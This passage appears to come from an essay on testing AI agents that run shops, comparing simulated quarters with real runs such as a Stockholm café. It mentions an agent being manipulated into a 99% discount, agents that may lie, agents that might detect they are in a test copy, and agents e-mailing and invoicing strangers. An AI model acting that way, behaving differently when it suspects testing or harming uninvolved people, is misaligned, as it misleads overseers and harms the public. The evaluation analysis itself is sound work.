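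A copy also begins from a situation that has already arisen, so repeating the song request measures how often a model would play the song once asked, but not how often listeners ask. An owner needs both numbers to estimate the risk of an incident. If such requests come once a month and the agent wrongly agrees to 5% of them, the chance of at least one incident is about 14% over a quarter and 46% over a year.

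Finally, models may learn that testers copy real shops. An agent running a real business would then have reason to suspect it was in a copy. Realistic copies are useful for testing, but they would also make it harder for the agent to recognise a real shop.

### Repeatability, cost and harm

It is hard to compare two managers of a real shop fairly because they can't both run it under the same conditions. In the Stockholm café, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 after Gemini had lost about $6,000 over a few months, and the café then seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper articles brought in unusual numbers of visitors, while GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business with existing staff. GPT-5.5 was also harder to manipulate than Gemini, which had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. This resistance to manipulation might explain some of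 the difference, but we can't tell how much from one change of manager.

Simulation is also much faster. A simulated quarter takes hours, and many can run at once. Running 59 real quarters one after another in the same shop would take more than 14 years, and the model would be out of date long before the last quarter ended. Running them all at the same time would avoid the wait but require leasing 59 shops.

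Simulation is cheaper too. The model fees for a simulated quarter of vending are lower than those for the average agent in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour contest, and a real shop also has to pay for rent, stock and staff.

Real runs are worth that expense because they include things no designer thought to put in a simulator, such as a bot check that keeps an agent out of a forum, or an influencer who offers to promote a café in return for something free. They also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the strangers who received e-mails and invoices from Bottleneck Labs' agents. It would be reasonable to require an agent to get through many simulated quarters before it deals with the public, though success in a simulator can't prove that it will behave well outside one.

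The table shows which conclusions each kind of run can support. The "Simulated year" column assumes repeated runs in several different markets, and the other two columns assume one or a few businesses.

| Claim | Simulated year | Real three-day run | Real run of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is capable of a particular mistake or lie | Yes, though it may have thought nobody was real | Yes, if it happens within three days | Yes, including mistakes that take weeks to develop |
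| The agent never makes that mistake | No, only that it is rare in these markets | No | No |
| The agent gets through at least 95% of quarters without bankruptcy | Yes, for similar simulated markets, after about 59 without a failure | No | No, because one shop gives only a few quarters |
| One model manages better than another | Yes, with enough runs of each | Only with many similar businesses at the same time | No, if the models ran the shop at different times |
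| The agent can find real customers | No | Yes, if it makes genuine sales | Yes, and whether they come back |
| The agent follows its own rules for months | Yes, in the simulated business | No | Yes, if nobody reminds it |
| A shorter stated period makes the agent less honest | Only if testers change the stated period and nothing else | No | No |
| The agent can run a real business without supervision | No | No, because it may not have needed help yet | Only for that business, and only if nobody stepped in |
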